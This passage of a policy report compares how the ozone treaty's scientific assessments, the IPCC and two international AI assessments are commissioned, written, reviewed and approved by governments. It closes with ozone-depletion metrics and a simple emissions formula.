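NOAA and NASA sponsor the assessment together with WMO, UNEP and the European Commission, and they also supply many of the people who run it. In both 2022 and 2026, one co-chair came from each agency. Fahey works at NOAA's Chemical Sciences Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, as did the 2022 assessment's coordinator and its graphics and layout coordinator. The laboratory also hosts the assessment's website. The 2026 chapter on policy scenarios has two lead authors, John Daniel of the same laboratory and Qing Liang of NASA.

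In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing that laboratory. Its budget for the 2026 fiscal year would have abolished NOAA's research office and all of the agency's research laboratories, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2025). NOAA's budget document, quoted by balancedweather in *BalancedWx Special*, lists the Chemical Sciences Laboratory among the closures, along with the Global Monitoring Laboratory and its sites in Alaska, Hawaii and American Samoa. The Global Monitoring Laboratory tracks the recovery of the ozone layer, according to Mongabay's *Trump's budget would end 7 decades of climate data collection* (2025).

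Congress left the proposal out of the spending law signed in January 2026, but the administration made it again for 2027 (House Science Committee, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026), the plan would move only some of the office's programs to other parts of NOAA, and would end funding for climate research, the laboratories and their partner institutes at universities. The committee, however, describes the plan as moving most of the office's research. The request would cut $1.6 billion from NOAA's $6.2 billion budget, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics.

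By late July 2026 a House committee had approved a bill that would keep the research office but cut its funding by 2%, and its report directed NOAA not to close or merge the laboratories. The Senate had not yet introduced a bill. NOAA had shrunk from over 12,200 full-time posts in 2024 to just over 11,000, and the administration wanted to cut about 1,500 more. The Congressional Research Service says the effects of the staff losses on NOAA's work are unclear.

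So far the budget fight has not stopped the assessment, and the Geneva meeting took place on the planned dates. In November 2026, NOAA and NASA scientists also reported on the Antarctic ozone hole (CIRES, *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record*, 2026). CIRES is one of the university institutes whose funding is at risk. Its researchers collect and check much of NOAA's ozone data, and one spent last winter taking measurements at the South Pole.

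If the laboratories closed, the parties could replace a co-chair at their next yearly meeting, and a university could probably take over the website and layout. Replacing the measurements would be much harder. WMO warned in September 2026 that the worldwide network of ground stations is already shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). NASA also plans to end the mission of Aura, a satellite that has monitored atmospheric chemistry since 2004, according to The Earth & I. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties discussed adding stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on matters such as how host countries would operate them.

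### What it costs, and which parts are lean

The assessments rely on a few agencies because of how the work is funded. The panels do not pay their members. Employers in developed countries cover their own experts' participation, and the parties pay for experts from developing countries to attend. The total cost of an assessment does not appear to have been published, and it would be hard to calculate because most of it is the working time of people employed by other organizations. The secretariat has claimed that no consulting firm could have done the job so cheaply.

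Having employers donate their staff's time saves the treaty money, but it also lets employers quietly block people from taking part. For ozone, the employers are mostly universities and public laboratories. Many leading AI researchers work for the companies whose products a panel would assess, so under the same arrangement those companies would donate much of the labor. An AI panel could avoid this by paying its authors, or at least those who take leave from a company, but it would then cost more than the ozone panel appears to.

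The parties are still looking for savings. At their November 2026 meeting they agreed to try shortening the 2027 working group meeting from five days to four, to use translation software for meeting documents and to hold some technical meetings in person less often. None of these measures shortens the scientific assessment.

Four co-chairs, a small steering committee and a coordinator can manage the whole assessment, and about 70 people who already know the material need one week to discuss the summary. An AI panel could copy this way of managing an assessment quickly and at little expense.

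Writing and reviewing an ozone assessment takes more than two years and the spare time of a couple of hundred scientists, and most of that effort goes into checking. An AI panel could save time by assessing fewer subjects at once, but cutting the external reviews would remove much of what makes a text credible without government approval. The laboratories, stations and satellites that supply the evidence cost the most, and the assessment's budget doesn't cover them. Governments had paid for much of that research before the panel existed, which is a large part of why the panel can be so small.

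## What government approval adds to an IPCC report and what it costs

Governments take part in nearly every stage of an IPCC report. They agree on its outline, nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve the summary. The parties to the ozone treaty do little between setting the assessment panels' questions and receiving the answers.

### From outline to approval

Governments first decide whether to have a report and when it should appear. Delegates, observer organizations and academics then hold a scoping meeting to draft an outline of chapter titles and short bullet points, which governments must approve. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes delegates weighing individual words even at this stage. Some have opposed the term "fossil fuel", and others the official term for countries' climate pledges. At Hangzhou in February 2025, governments agreed on the outlines of the three main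 reports in the current cycle, but the session ended more than 30 hours late, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines no decision on delivery timeline*.

Once the outline is done, authors are nominated and draft the chapters on their own. The fifth assessment, completed in 2014, took six years and involved more than 800 authors and review editors from 85 countries, according to the Japanese edition of the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* (2014). Experts and governments comment on the report's second draft and the draft summary, and governments then review the summary again.

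Government approval affects each Summary for Policymakers before the approval session begins. About 50 authors write each one. For *Inside the IPCC* (2024), O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues attended twelve authors' meetings during the sixth assessment and conducted more than 200 interviews. They found that authors often censor themselves before the session, dropping statements and figures that drew hostile comments from governments. Authors on the mitigation report, for example, withdrew a figure on how feasible various ways of cutting emissions were, partly because of hostile comments and partly because the research was new. The figure remained only in the longer Technical Summary, which few policymakers read.

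The approval session usually lasts a week. Staff project the summary onto a large screen, with each sentence in yellow while delegates discuss it and in green once they have approved it. Authors sit on the podium and judge whether a proposed change is consistent with the underlying chapter. If a few delegations object, the chair sends them to an informal "huddle" with the authors. If many do, the chair sets up a formal contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If governments cannot agree, they can record the dissent in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the passage. Governments accept the full report, which runs to more than 1,000 pages, without examining it line by line, and its authors remain responsible for it.

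Negotiating government approval takes one week of an IPCC cycle that lasts five to seven years. Most of the cycle goes into scoping, writing and reviewing, so an AI panel that copied the IPCC but left out the approval session would still be slow.

### Who does the approving

In principle all 195 member governments approve the summary, but according to the book chapter *The Politics of Approval*, an average of 111 have attended the session that approves each cycle's final report, and most attending countries send a single delegate, who cannot be in two contact groups at once. About 30 countries do most of the talking. During approval of the three main reports of the sixth assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

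Summary authors come from an even smaller group of countries. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34% of them in the fifth and sixth assessments. Approval gives developing countries a chance to challenge a text written largely by scientists from richer ones. The ozone assessment gives them no such chance, although its lead authors have also come mostly from rich countries.

### What governments change

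Most interventions are harmless or helpful. Delegates ask what a term means, swap words and reorder sentences. De Pryck thinks that most government comments make the summary clearer, and that delegates sometimes give abstract statements a needed "reality check". Some delegates also defend the science. During the sixth assessment, Caribbean states often spoke up for the authors on the 1.5°C temperature goal and the urgency of cutting emissions.

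Other interventions are plainly meant to weaken the text. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed toning down the finding that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, for instance by removing "very". The published summary kept "very likely". By the sixth assessment Saudi Arabia had shifted its focus from the causes of warming to the remedies. *The Politics of Approval* counts seven attempts by Saudi delegates in the session on mitigation to insert "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions, which would have left room for fossil fuels burned with carbon capture.

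The best-documented deletions date from 2014, when governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The mitigation report's draft summary for policymakers included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Developed countries liked this approach, but some developing countries with fast-growing emissions feared that negotiators would use the figures against them. They preferred the older division between developed and developing countries, which placed the duty to cut emissions on developed countries. A contact group met over three days without agreeing, and governments then deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs. The authors published the figures in *Science*, and one of them complained that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers.

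Approval also makes summaries longer, because governments ask for additions and clarifications. The summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments grew by 17–53% on average. In the sixth, the mitigation summary went from 31 pages to 53.

The authors do have some power to resist. In 1995 Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when the alternative was a footnote naming it as the only country to disagree. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but became more cooperative when its authors threatened to resign.

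In the IPCC's sixth assessment, governments approved the summary on the physical climate on time, the one on impacts a day late and the one on mitigation more than 40 hours late. This suggests that governments fight harder over a report when it deals more directly with who should act and who should pay. Governments approving a similar summary on AI might agree more easily on a chapter about how models work than on one comparing countries' safeguards.

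### What governments own afterwards

In return, governments share responsibility for the result. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that because all governments had approved the latest report, they had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck explains that participants generally expect a government that has approved a statement in the IPCC not to dispute it in the climate talks. Campaigners have also begun to use the approved summaries as evidence in court.

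This ownership has limits. After approving the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had it recorded in the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate conference later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. A government can evidently agree to every sentence of a summary and still refuse to act on it or even welcome the report.

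### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

The IPCC's member governments also control its timetable and budget, and they decide by consensus. In October 2026 they met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), many countries want all three reports in time for the "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's review of collective progress, which ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in calling for the reports on impacts and mitigation to come out afterwards.

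The case for waiting is part obstruction and part practical concern about time. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years to meet the stocktake's schedule. Under the slowest of the four options being considered, the last report would be published in July 2029. But the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publication by the end of 2028 was possible only if governments settled the timetable by the end of 2026.

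At a resumed online session that ended on 4 December 2026, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable for AR7 until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)). Robert Vautard, who co-leads the report on the physical climate, called the IPCC's cheerful press release "misleading" and said work would continue "under very difficult conditions". *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn 2026) reported that IPCC authors had already warned of a funding shortage in an open letter.

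Line-by-line approval did not cause this deadlock, since there is no text to approve yet, but both come from the idea that the assessment belongs to governments collectively. An AI panel that adopted this idea for the sake of approval would have to protect its schedule separately, for example by fixing the publication date in its founding resolution. The ozone parties do something similar by setting a deadline three years ahead.

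### The case for approval in AI

Pouget and colleagues knew about most of these problems when they recommended in 2024 that the UN follow the IPCC's example. They argued that no single process could meet all the demands on an AI assessment. Including more countries makes the assessment slower and less focused. Requiring peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but excludes much of what AI companies know. They therefore proposed two reports, so that each could be designed to do one job well.

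The UN report would appear every few years, cover benefits as well as risks, and involve governments throughout. Its proposers thought that reaching agreement would be politically valuable in itself, because the officials who worked on the text would also take part in other international forums and make policy at home. The broad scope would matter too, because many governments worry more about missing out on AI than about catastrophic risks, and might ignore a report that covered only those risks.

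The other report would cover only the risks of advanced AI, and independent academics would write it at least once a year. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have no control over the text, so the authors could make forecasts, which governments would be likely to politicize. Pouget and colleagues suggested three possible hosts: the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD (a club of mostly wealthy countries) and the International Science Council. The UN could formally request the yearly report as material for its own, but neither report would have to wait for the other.

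They also considered two lighter ways of involving governments. The table compares them with the IPCC and the ozone panel.

| Body | Governments' role before drafting | Governments' role in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Approve the outline and nominate authors | Approve the summary line by line |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | Help set the scope and outline | Approve the summary, usually in less detail |
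| UNSCEAR (atomic radiation) | Commission reports and supply data | Review drafts but do not approve them |
| Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel | Set the questions and endorse the co-chairs | None |

IPBES forms working groups as it needs them and uses government reports and indigenous knowledge alongside journal articles. Pouget and colleagues thought this flexibility had made it less consistent and less relevant to policy. They believed UNSCEAR could manage without government approval because its science is fairly stable, it avoids judging the economic benefits of nuclear technology or setting safety standards, and only 31 countries sit on its committee. None of these three advantages applies to AI. The UN General Assembly also gives UNSCEAR's reports authority by acknowledging them in resolutions.

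But ozone lacked them too in the early years, and governments still accepted the scientific panel's reports. TEAP helped by handling the economic questions so that the scientists didn't have to. Even so, fast-moving science and commercial interests alone cannot make approval necessary.

Pouget and colleagues admitted that an IPCC for AI might be too ambitious, because the IPCC had become more politicized and bodies modeled on it had never had the same influence. The deadlock over the seventh assessment has strengthened that concern. Pouget and colleagues also thought that if the world could have only one process, a scientific report led by the UN would be the most viable.

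### The case against it

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* drew nearly the opposite lesson from the IPCC. They warned of political pressure and pointed out that IPCC reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of model projections. A body that needed everyone's consent would give AI developers, or governments acting for them, many chances to play down the risks.

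The climate panel's history offers some support for this fear. At the first approval session, in 1990, lobbyists from the oil and coal industries could propose wording themselves. By 1995 the chair was asking observers to leave the speaking to governments, but the Saudi delegation exchanged notes with the head of the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, while raising repeated objections (*The Politics of Approval*). An AI company could similarly try to influence a report through a friendly delegation, even if it could not speak in the session itself.

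The evidence that approval lowers the IPCC's estimates is weaker. The workshop's 22 participants were experts on AI, cybersecurity and risk who did not study approval sessions, and cautious scientists can understate a danger even without pressure from governments. Researchers who did study the sessions describe attempts to lower the stated certainty of findings, and some participants say that some of these succeeded, but the large deletions of 2014 concerned responsibility for emissions. The effect could still be worse for AI, because many estimates of AI risk rest on expert judgment, which authors would find harder to defend against a determined delegate than a temperature record.

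The participants did not think that excluding governments would solve everything, because a small specialist body might struggle to win trust or get the information it needed. They thought that protecting a panel from pressure while keeping it legitimate was at least as much a political problem as a technical one.

### The report the two systems wrote together

In the early 2000s, the parties to the ozone and climate treaties jointly invited the IPCC and TEAP to report on substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, because HFCs concerned both treaties. The IPCC accepted in February 2003, and the report was due in early 2005. A steering committee from TEAP and two of the IPCC's working groups supervised more than 100 authors.

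The joint IPCC/TEAP special report on the ozone layer and climate followed IPCC rules, including review by governments. The Climate Change Science Program Office's notice to American experts, *IPCC/TEAP Special Report on Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate* (2004), gave them until 2 November 2004 to send in comments. Panels of federal scientists and program managers then had ten days to turn these into a single US government submission. Experts who wrote directly to the IPCC had no say in the official American position.

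The timetable allowed about two years, less than half the length of a normal IPCC cycle. A report that involves governments can evidently be finished reasonably quickly if its question is narrow enough. A UN panel on AI could reserve government approval for a few such reports, on subjects that governments are preparing to negotiate.

TEAP already covered these chemicals in its reports to the ozone parties, but the joint report followed the stricter IPCC procedure once it was also going to the climate negotiators. This suggests that the choice of procedure depended on the negotiation the report would inform rather than on the chemistry.

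### Why the ozone parties did not need approval

Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, four years before they had a climate treaty. According to *The Controlled Panel*, a popular history by thegoodclimate, UNEP head Mostafa Tolba had wanted to repeat his success with ozone and favored a panel of independent scientists. The US government distrusted that plan and pushed for an "intergovernmental mechanism" instead. Its Department of Energy had rejected an influential scientific report on warming because government officials had not prepared it. One likely motive for involving governments in the science was to gain more control over any decisions that might follow, since no treaty procedure yet existed through which a government could block an unwelcome measure.

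By the time the first assessment under the Montreal Protocol appeared in 1989, the parties had already agreed to the treaty and kept every decision about its limits for themselves. A government that disliked the scientists' conclusions could contest them at the next meeting, where it had a vote, so it had little reason to argue over the wording of a report.

A treaty does not by itself end disputes over how the science is summarized. The world has had a climate treaty since 1992, and the struggle over the IPCC's summaries has intensified as governments have realized how much the wording affects negotiations. The climate treaties left largely open which countries should cut emissions and by how much, so a figure that sorts countries by income can strengthen one side's case. The Montreal Protocol set special terms for developing countries in the treaty itself, so its scientists could report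 on chlorine in the stratosphere without reopening the question of what each country was obliged to do.

As with climate in 1988, governments have no treaty procedure for AI, so they may want control of the report's text. The UN AI Panel's mandate requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive", which is meant to reassure them. That may work for general findings, but governments will be harder to reassure about specific ones. Unlike a global temperature record, almost any finding about the most capable AI models reflects on a handful of identifiable companies, most of them American or Chinese.

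## How the existing AI assessments are written and who controls the text

Governments do not approve the text of either international assessment of AI. A single scientist makes the final decisions on the text of the International AI Safety Report. On the UN AI Panel, 40 experts make those decisions together. They had to produce their first report within four months of their first meeting, and the governments that appointed them gave them no rules of procedure.

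### A report under one chair

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) explains that Britain announced the report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The government published the working rules the following February in its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair appoints the writers and has final authority over the report's scope, content and wording. The writers may cite high-quality work that no journal has reviewed, including the preprints and company reports that the ozone assessment's rule on journal papers would exclude. They may not recommend policies.

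Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country at the summit could nominate one member, and the UN, the EU and later the OECD each nominated one too. Some countries chose officials and others researchers. In 2024 the American member came from the Commerce Department, the British member was the government's chief scientific adviser, and the Japanese member worked for Sony.

Under the rules, the panel comments on drafts of each report and meets at least twice while it is being written, with Bengio presiding. He and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus. If they fail, he decides, and members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

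The interim report of May 2024 recorded a dissent from Ireland's representative, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, in a one-page section called "Differing views". *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, again lists him as a panel member. Unlike an IPCC delegate, an adviser to the AI report can only put an objection on record, and so gains little by objecting as a bargaining tactic.

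This arrangement worked only because the sponsoring government accepted it. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it had been important to him that Britain agree to the writers' "complete independence".

### Two editions and two updates

The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second was produced. Planning began in February 2025, about a year before publication. More than 30 people wrote the text, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, to 24 senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The 18 companies that sent reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

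The writers incorporated the comments "where appropriate" and decided for themselves when that was. The AI report could easily add review editors like those of the ozone assessment. These editors would be especially useful when some reviewers work for companies whose products the report discusses.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published two shorter updates between the editions, both titled *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. Both resemble the ozone panels' short reports on single questions, although no treaty meeting had asked for them.

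The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. It drops the previous edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN AI Panel's work. Pouget and colleagues had recommended much the same division of work, with governments negotiating the UN report, but the UN created a second independent report instead.

The United States declined to back the 2026 edition and is not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers. The report still came out, but American reluctance could have delayed or weakened it if it had needed consensus. The United States gave up its influence over the text by leaving, but the report lost the support of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

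Britain remains harder to replace. Nine of the secretariat's 14 members work for the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. The ozone assessment relies on two American agencies in a similar way, but it can fall back on a treaty secretariat and the WMO.

### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN held an open call in autumn 2025 and says it drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres said the UN's telecommunication agency (ITU), its digital office and UNESCO had reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly, which voted on them as a single list.

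The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States requested the recorded vote, and both it and Paraguay opposed the list. The US representative called the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The resolution founding the panel had passed without a vote six months earlier. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the Russian expert's links with a state-owned bank. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

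The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and no country can have more than two members. The United States and China, whose companies make almost all the leading general-purpose models, therefore have two each. Both Americans are university professors. The United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, all of whom are nationals of other countries.

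At least five members of the UN AI Panel had already worked on the International AI Safety Report: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, had been the UN's nominee on the report's advisory panel. The overlap gives the UN AI Panel some of the experience that ozone scientists pass on from one assessment to the next, but it also makes the two AI assessments less independent of each other than they look.

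The ozone parties endorse only the co-chairs of their assessment panels, but the General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the UN AI Panel, considering region, gender and discipline as well as expertise. Those members have to cover subjects as different as child safety and chip supply, although they can set up working groups and consult outsiders informally.

### The preliminary report

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The members had until July to produce something for the first Global Dialogue.

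Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write their own rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions, whereas at the IPCC and IPBES a plenary of member governments sets them.

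The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the panel on matters of content. Nine staff from UN bodies served as rapporteurs. The panel plans to consult outside experts more widely for its later reports.

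The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), it sets out findings in seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

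The panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists. It says the report represents a "broad consensus" and that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. The findings do not represent the views of the UN or any government, and the UN says it neither reviews nor approves them. The first full report is due in 2027.

Guterres welcomed the preliminary report and told governments not to wait, according to UN News' *'The science is here'*. But governments had no obligation to respond, and the report's provisional status gives them an easy reason not to.

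### The four processes compared

| | Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The parties, with a list of questions | Governments, by approving an outline | Governments at the Bletchley summit, in general terms; the chair sets the scope | The General Assembly, in general terms; the panel chooses its themes |
| Who writes | Authors chosen by the co-chairs and steering committee | Scientists, with nominations from governments | Writers chosen by the chair | The 40 members, with drafting help from UN staff |
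| Who approves | About 70 scientists, at a week-long meeting | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| How long | More than two years | Five to seven years | About a year | Four months for the preliminary report, then yearly |
| How many people | About 230, of whom 58 wrote the main chapters (2022) | More than 800 authors and review editors (2014) | Over 100, of whom more than 30 write | 40 members and a small support staff |

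### Is the UN panel independent?

A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel was asking the public to take its independence on trust. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

They found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they can the IPCC's summaries. The UN addresses this concern well, because nobody outside the panel approves the text and members have promised not to take instructions from any government. It addresses concerns about money and personal interests less well. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but gives no amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests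 to the UN, but the report does not include the declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database, and Tucker and colleagues want the panel to be similarly open.

They also accused the panel of playing down disagreement. They argued that forty experts from different disciplines will disagree about AI, and that readers need to see the competing positions and how strong the evidence is for each. A reader can tell from the disclaimer about "broad consensus" that some members disagree with something, but not who they are or what they disagree with. Seoighe's dissent in the 2024 interim report was more informative because readers could see whose it was.

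The panel's best defense is that it had very little time and labeled the result preliminary. This excuses the lack of a polished method but doesn't explain why the panel left out declarations that members were already required to make. In February, Britain had asked the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

Critics disagree about the panel's breadth. Tucker and colleagues complained that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, in line with the research interests of some prominent members, and covers the everyday harms of existing systems only thinly. They also objected to its reliance on evidence from AI developers. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had the opposite worry before the panel had any members. Its *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) warned that the panel's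 aims might become too diffuse, mixing safety research with a wide range of UN development goals. Both complaints stem from the vague mandate, because the panel would not have had to justify its own priorities if governments had asked it specific questions.

AEI also predicted that a body that seeks consensus would be too slow for AI. The panel nevertheless published within four months of its first meeting, though it did so before the wider consultation with outside experts that it now plans. AEI's worry about money looks better founded, because the panel depends on voluntary contributions. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling these contributions so that no donor's support could be tied to a particular piece of work. They would also separate the scientific work from the UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims.

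Oweke worries that the panel may be too far removed from governments. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted a modest channel for administrative guidance and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. He argues that governments can ignore findings from a body with no connection to them. The ozone system shows that governments can be connected to a panel without editing its text, because the parties write the questions.

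Governments cannot edit the panel's reports, but they still have political disputes over the panel and can try to change its mandate or resources. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance that also dealt with support for the panel and the Global Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States, Britain and the EU. The dispute was about the UN's role and procedure, not the panel's findings.

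### A vote instead of a veto

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, April 2025) proposed a way to give governments some control without letting any one of them block a report. The UN was still negotiating the panel's design at the time.

Their plan had three tiers. Working groups, each with 15 to 20 specialists, would cover capabilities and risks, economic and social impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to government or industry would combine the groups' work into a yearly report. The top tier, a council of 40 states elected by the General Assembly, would review and approve the report. Industry would have its own advisory council, and each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties.

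The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus but could approve it by a two-thirds majority. With 40 states, 27 votes would be enough to amend a sentence or approve the report.

Voting would prevent one or two stubborn delegations from holding up a passage, which is the IPCC's most familiar problem. Morse and colleagues thought voting was necessary to publish every year, and that governments would pay more attention to a report they had helped to shape. They pointed out that the General Assembly already requires a two-thirds majority on important questions.

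But their system has two weaknesses. First, 27 states could overrule the experts, whereas at the IPCC the authors judge whether a proposed change is consistent with the science. Second, although a small group could not change a sentence, 14 states voting together could refuse to approve the whole report, and they could use that threat to bargain over wording, much as IPCC delegations do now.

The ozone parties also vote, but on the treaty's limits. Morse and colleagues had no limits to put to a vote, so their plan had governments vote on findings, which are much less suitable for a majority to settle. The General Assembly rejected this part of the plan when it created a single panel of experts with no council above it.

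Other parts of the plan would still be useful. Morse and colleagues wanted each report to include every credible position on a disputed question, which would address Tucker and colleagues' complaint about smoothed-over disagreement. The panel could also let governments add dissenting footnotes without giving them a vote. The International AI Safety Report already offers such footnotes to the experts governments nominate, and this has not noticeably slowed the report.

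### Whether AI already has the lean half of the ozone model

The two existing AI assessments are already written mostly the way the ozone assessments are. Experts control both texts, and governments cannot rewrite either. The International AI Safety Report has about half as many writers as the main chapters of the 2022 ozone assessment and takes less than half the time. Because the AI assessments already avoid approval sessions like the IPCC's, avoiding those sessions is not a reason to adopt the ozone model.

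The AI assessments have less of the checking that helps ozone scientists work without government approval. The rules of the International AI Safety Report let one person, Yoshua Bengio, decide its final wording, and he also co-chairs the UN AI Panel. He shares the work with many others, and the rules require him to draw on experts with a range of views. But if he misjudged how likely some danger was, the same error could appear in both assessments.

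The AI assessments could be checked more thoroughly without a treaty or much money. The International AI Safety Report could appoint review editors and a second chair whose views on the most extreme risks differ from the current chair's. The UN panel could publish its procedures and its members' interests, and send its first full report for external review before releasing it in 2027. Neither body can create the other half of the ozone model, a group of governments that must consider the findings.

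## How ozone scientists measure the problem and what AI assessors can measure

Even with better procedures, the AI panels would have no equivalent of air sampling, which from the start has let ozone scientists check what governments and companies tell them. CFCs last so long that winds spread them around the planet, so a few stations in remote places can detect a change in the world's emissions, whoever caused it.

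### Ozone depletion potential and equivalent chlorine

Some chemicals destroy far more ozone than others, so the parties needed a common unit before they could put several of them under one limit. They chose ozone depletion potential (ODP), the ratio of the ozone a chemical destroys to the ozone an equal weight of CFC-11 destroys. They revised the ODP of methyl bromide in 1995. Scientists calculate ODPs with computer models of the atmosphere or estimate them with a simpler formula.

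ODP ≈ (f / f₁₁) × (τ / τ₁₁) × (M₁₁ / M) × (c + αb) / 3

Here f is the fraction of the gas that has broken down and released its chlorine or bromine by the time it reaches a given part of the stratosphere. The gas's lifetime is τ and its molecular weight is M, while c and b are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in each molecule. The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms. A bromine atom destroys α times as much ozone as a chlorine atom, and α is about 60.

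HCFC-22, a refrigerant that replaced some CFCs, has one chlorine atom and no bromine. It lasts about 12 years, compared with 52 for CFC-11, and releases its chlorine in the stratosphere about 28% as readily as CFC-11 does. Its ODP is 0.28 × (12/52) × (137.4/86.5) × 1/3, or about 0.034. The treaty uses an older, higher figure of 0.055.

Scientists judge the state of the stratosphere as a whole by adding up the contributions of all the gases to get a figure called equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC).

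EESC(t) = sum over all gases of f × (c + αb) × x(t − Γ)

The new terms are x, the gas's concentration near the ground, and Γ, the time that air takes to reach the stratosphere. Γ is about three years for the middle latitudes and five or six for the poles, so the air in today's ozone layer was near the ground several years ago. Concentrations are in parts per trillion (ppt), or molecules of the gas per trillion molecules of air. CFC-11 at 230 ppt adds about 0.47 × 3 × 230, or 324 ppt, to the total. Halon-1301, which has one bromine atom, adds more than 50 ppt from a concentration of only about 3 ppt.

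EESC is a steadier measure than the size of the ozone hole, which depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and its maximum ozone deficit was over 25% below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. A government that judged the treaty by the size of the hole would have changed its assessment within a year. The amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has been falling slowly since about 2000. It is about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

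### Working out emissions from the air

If scientists know how much of a gas the atmosphere holds and how fast it breaks down, they can calculate how much people must be emitting. The simplest method treats the atmosphere as a single well-mixed box.

E = dB/dt + B/τ

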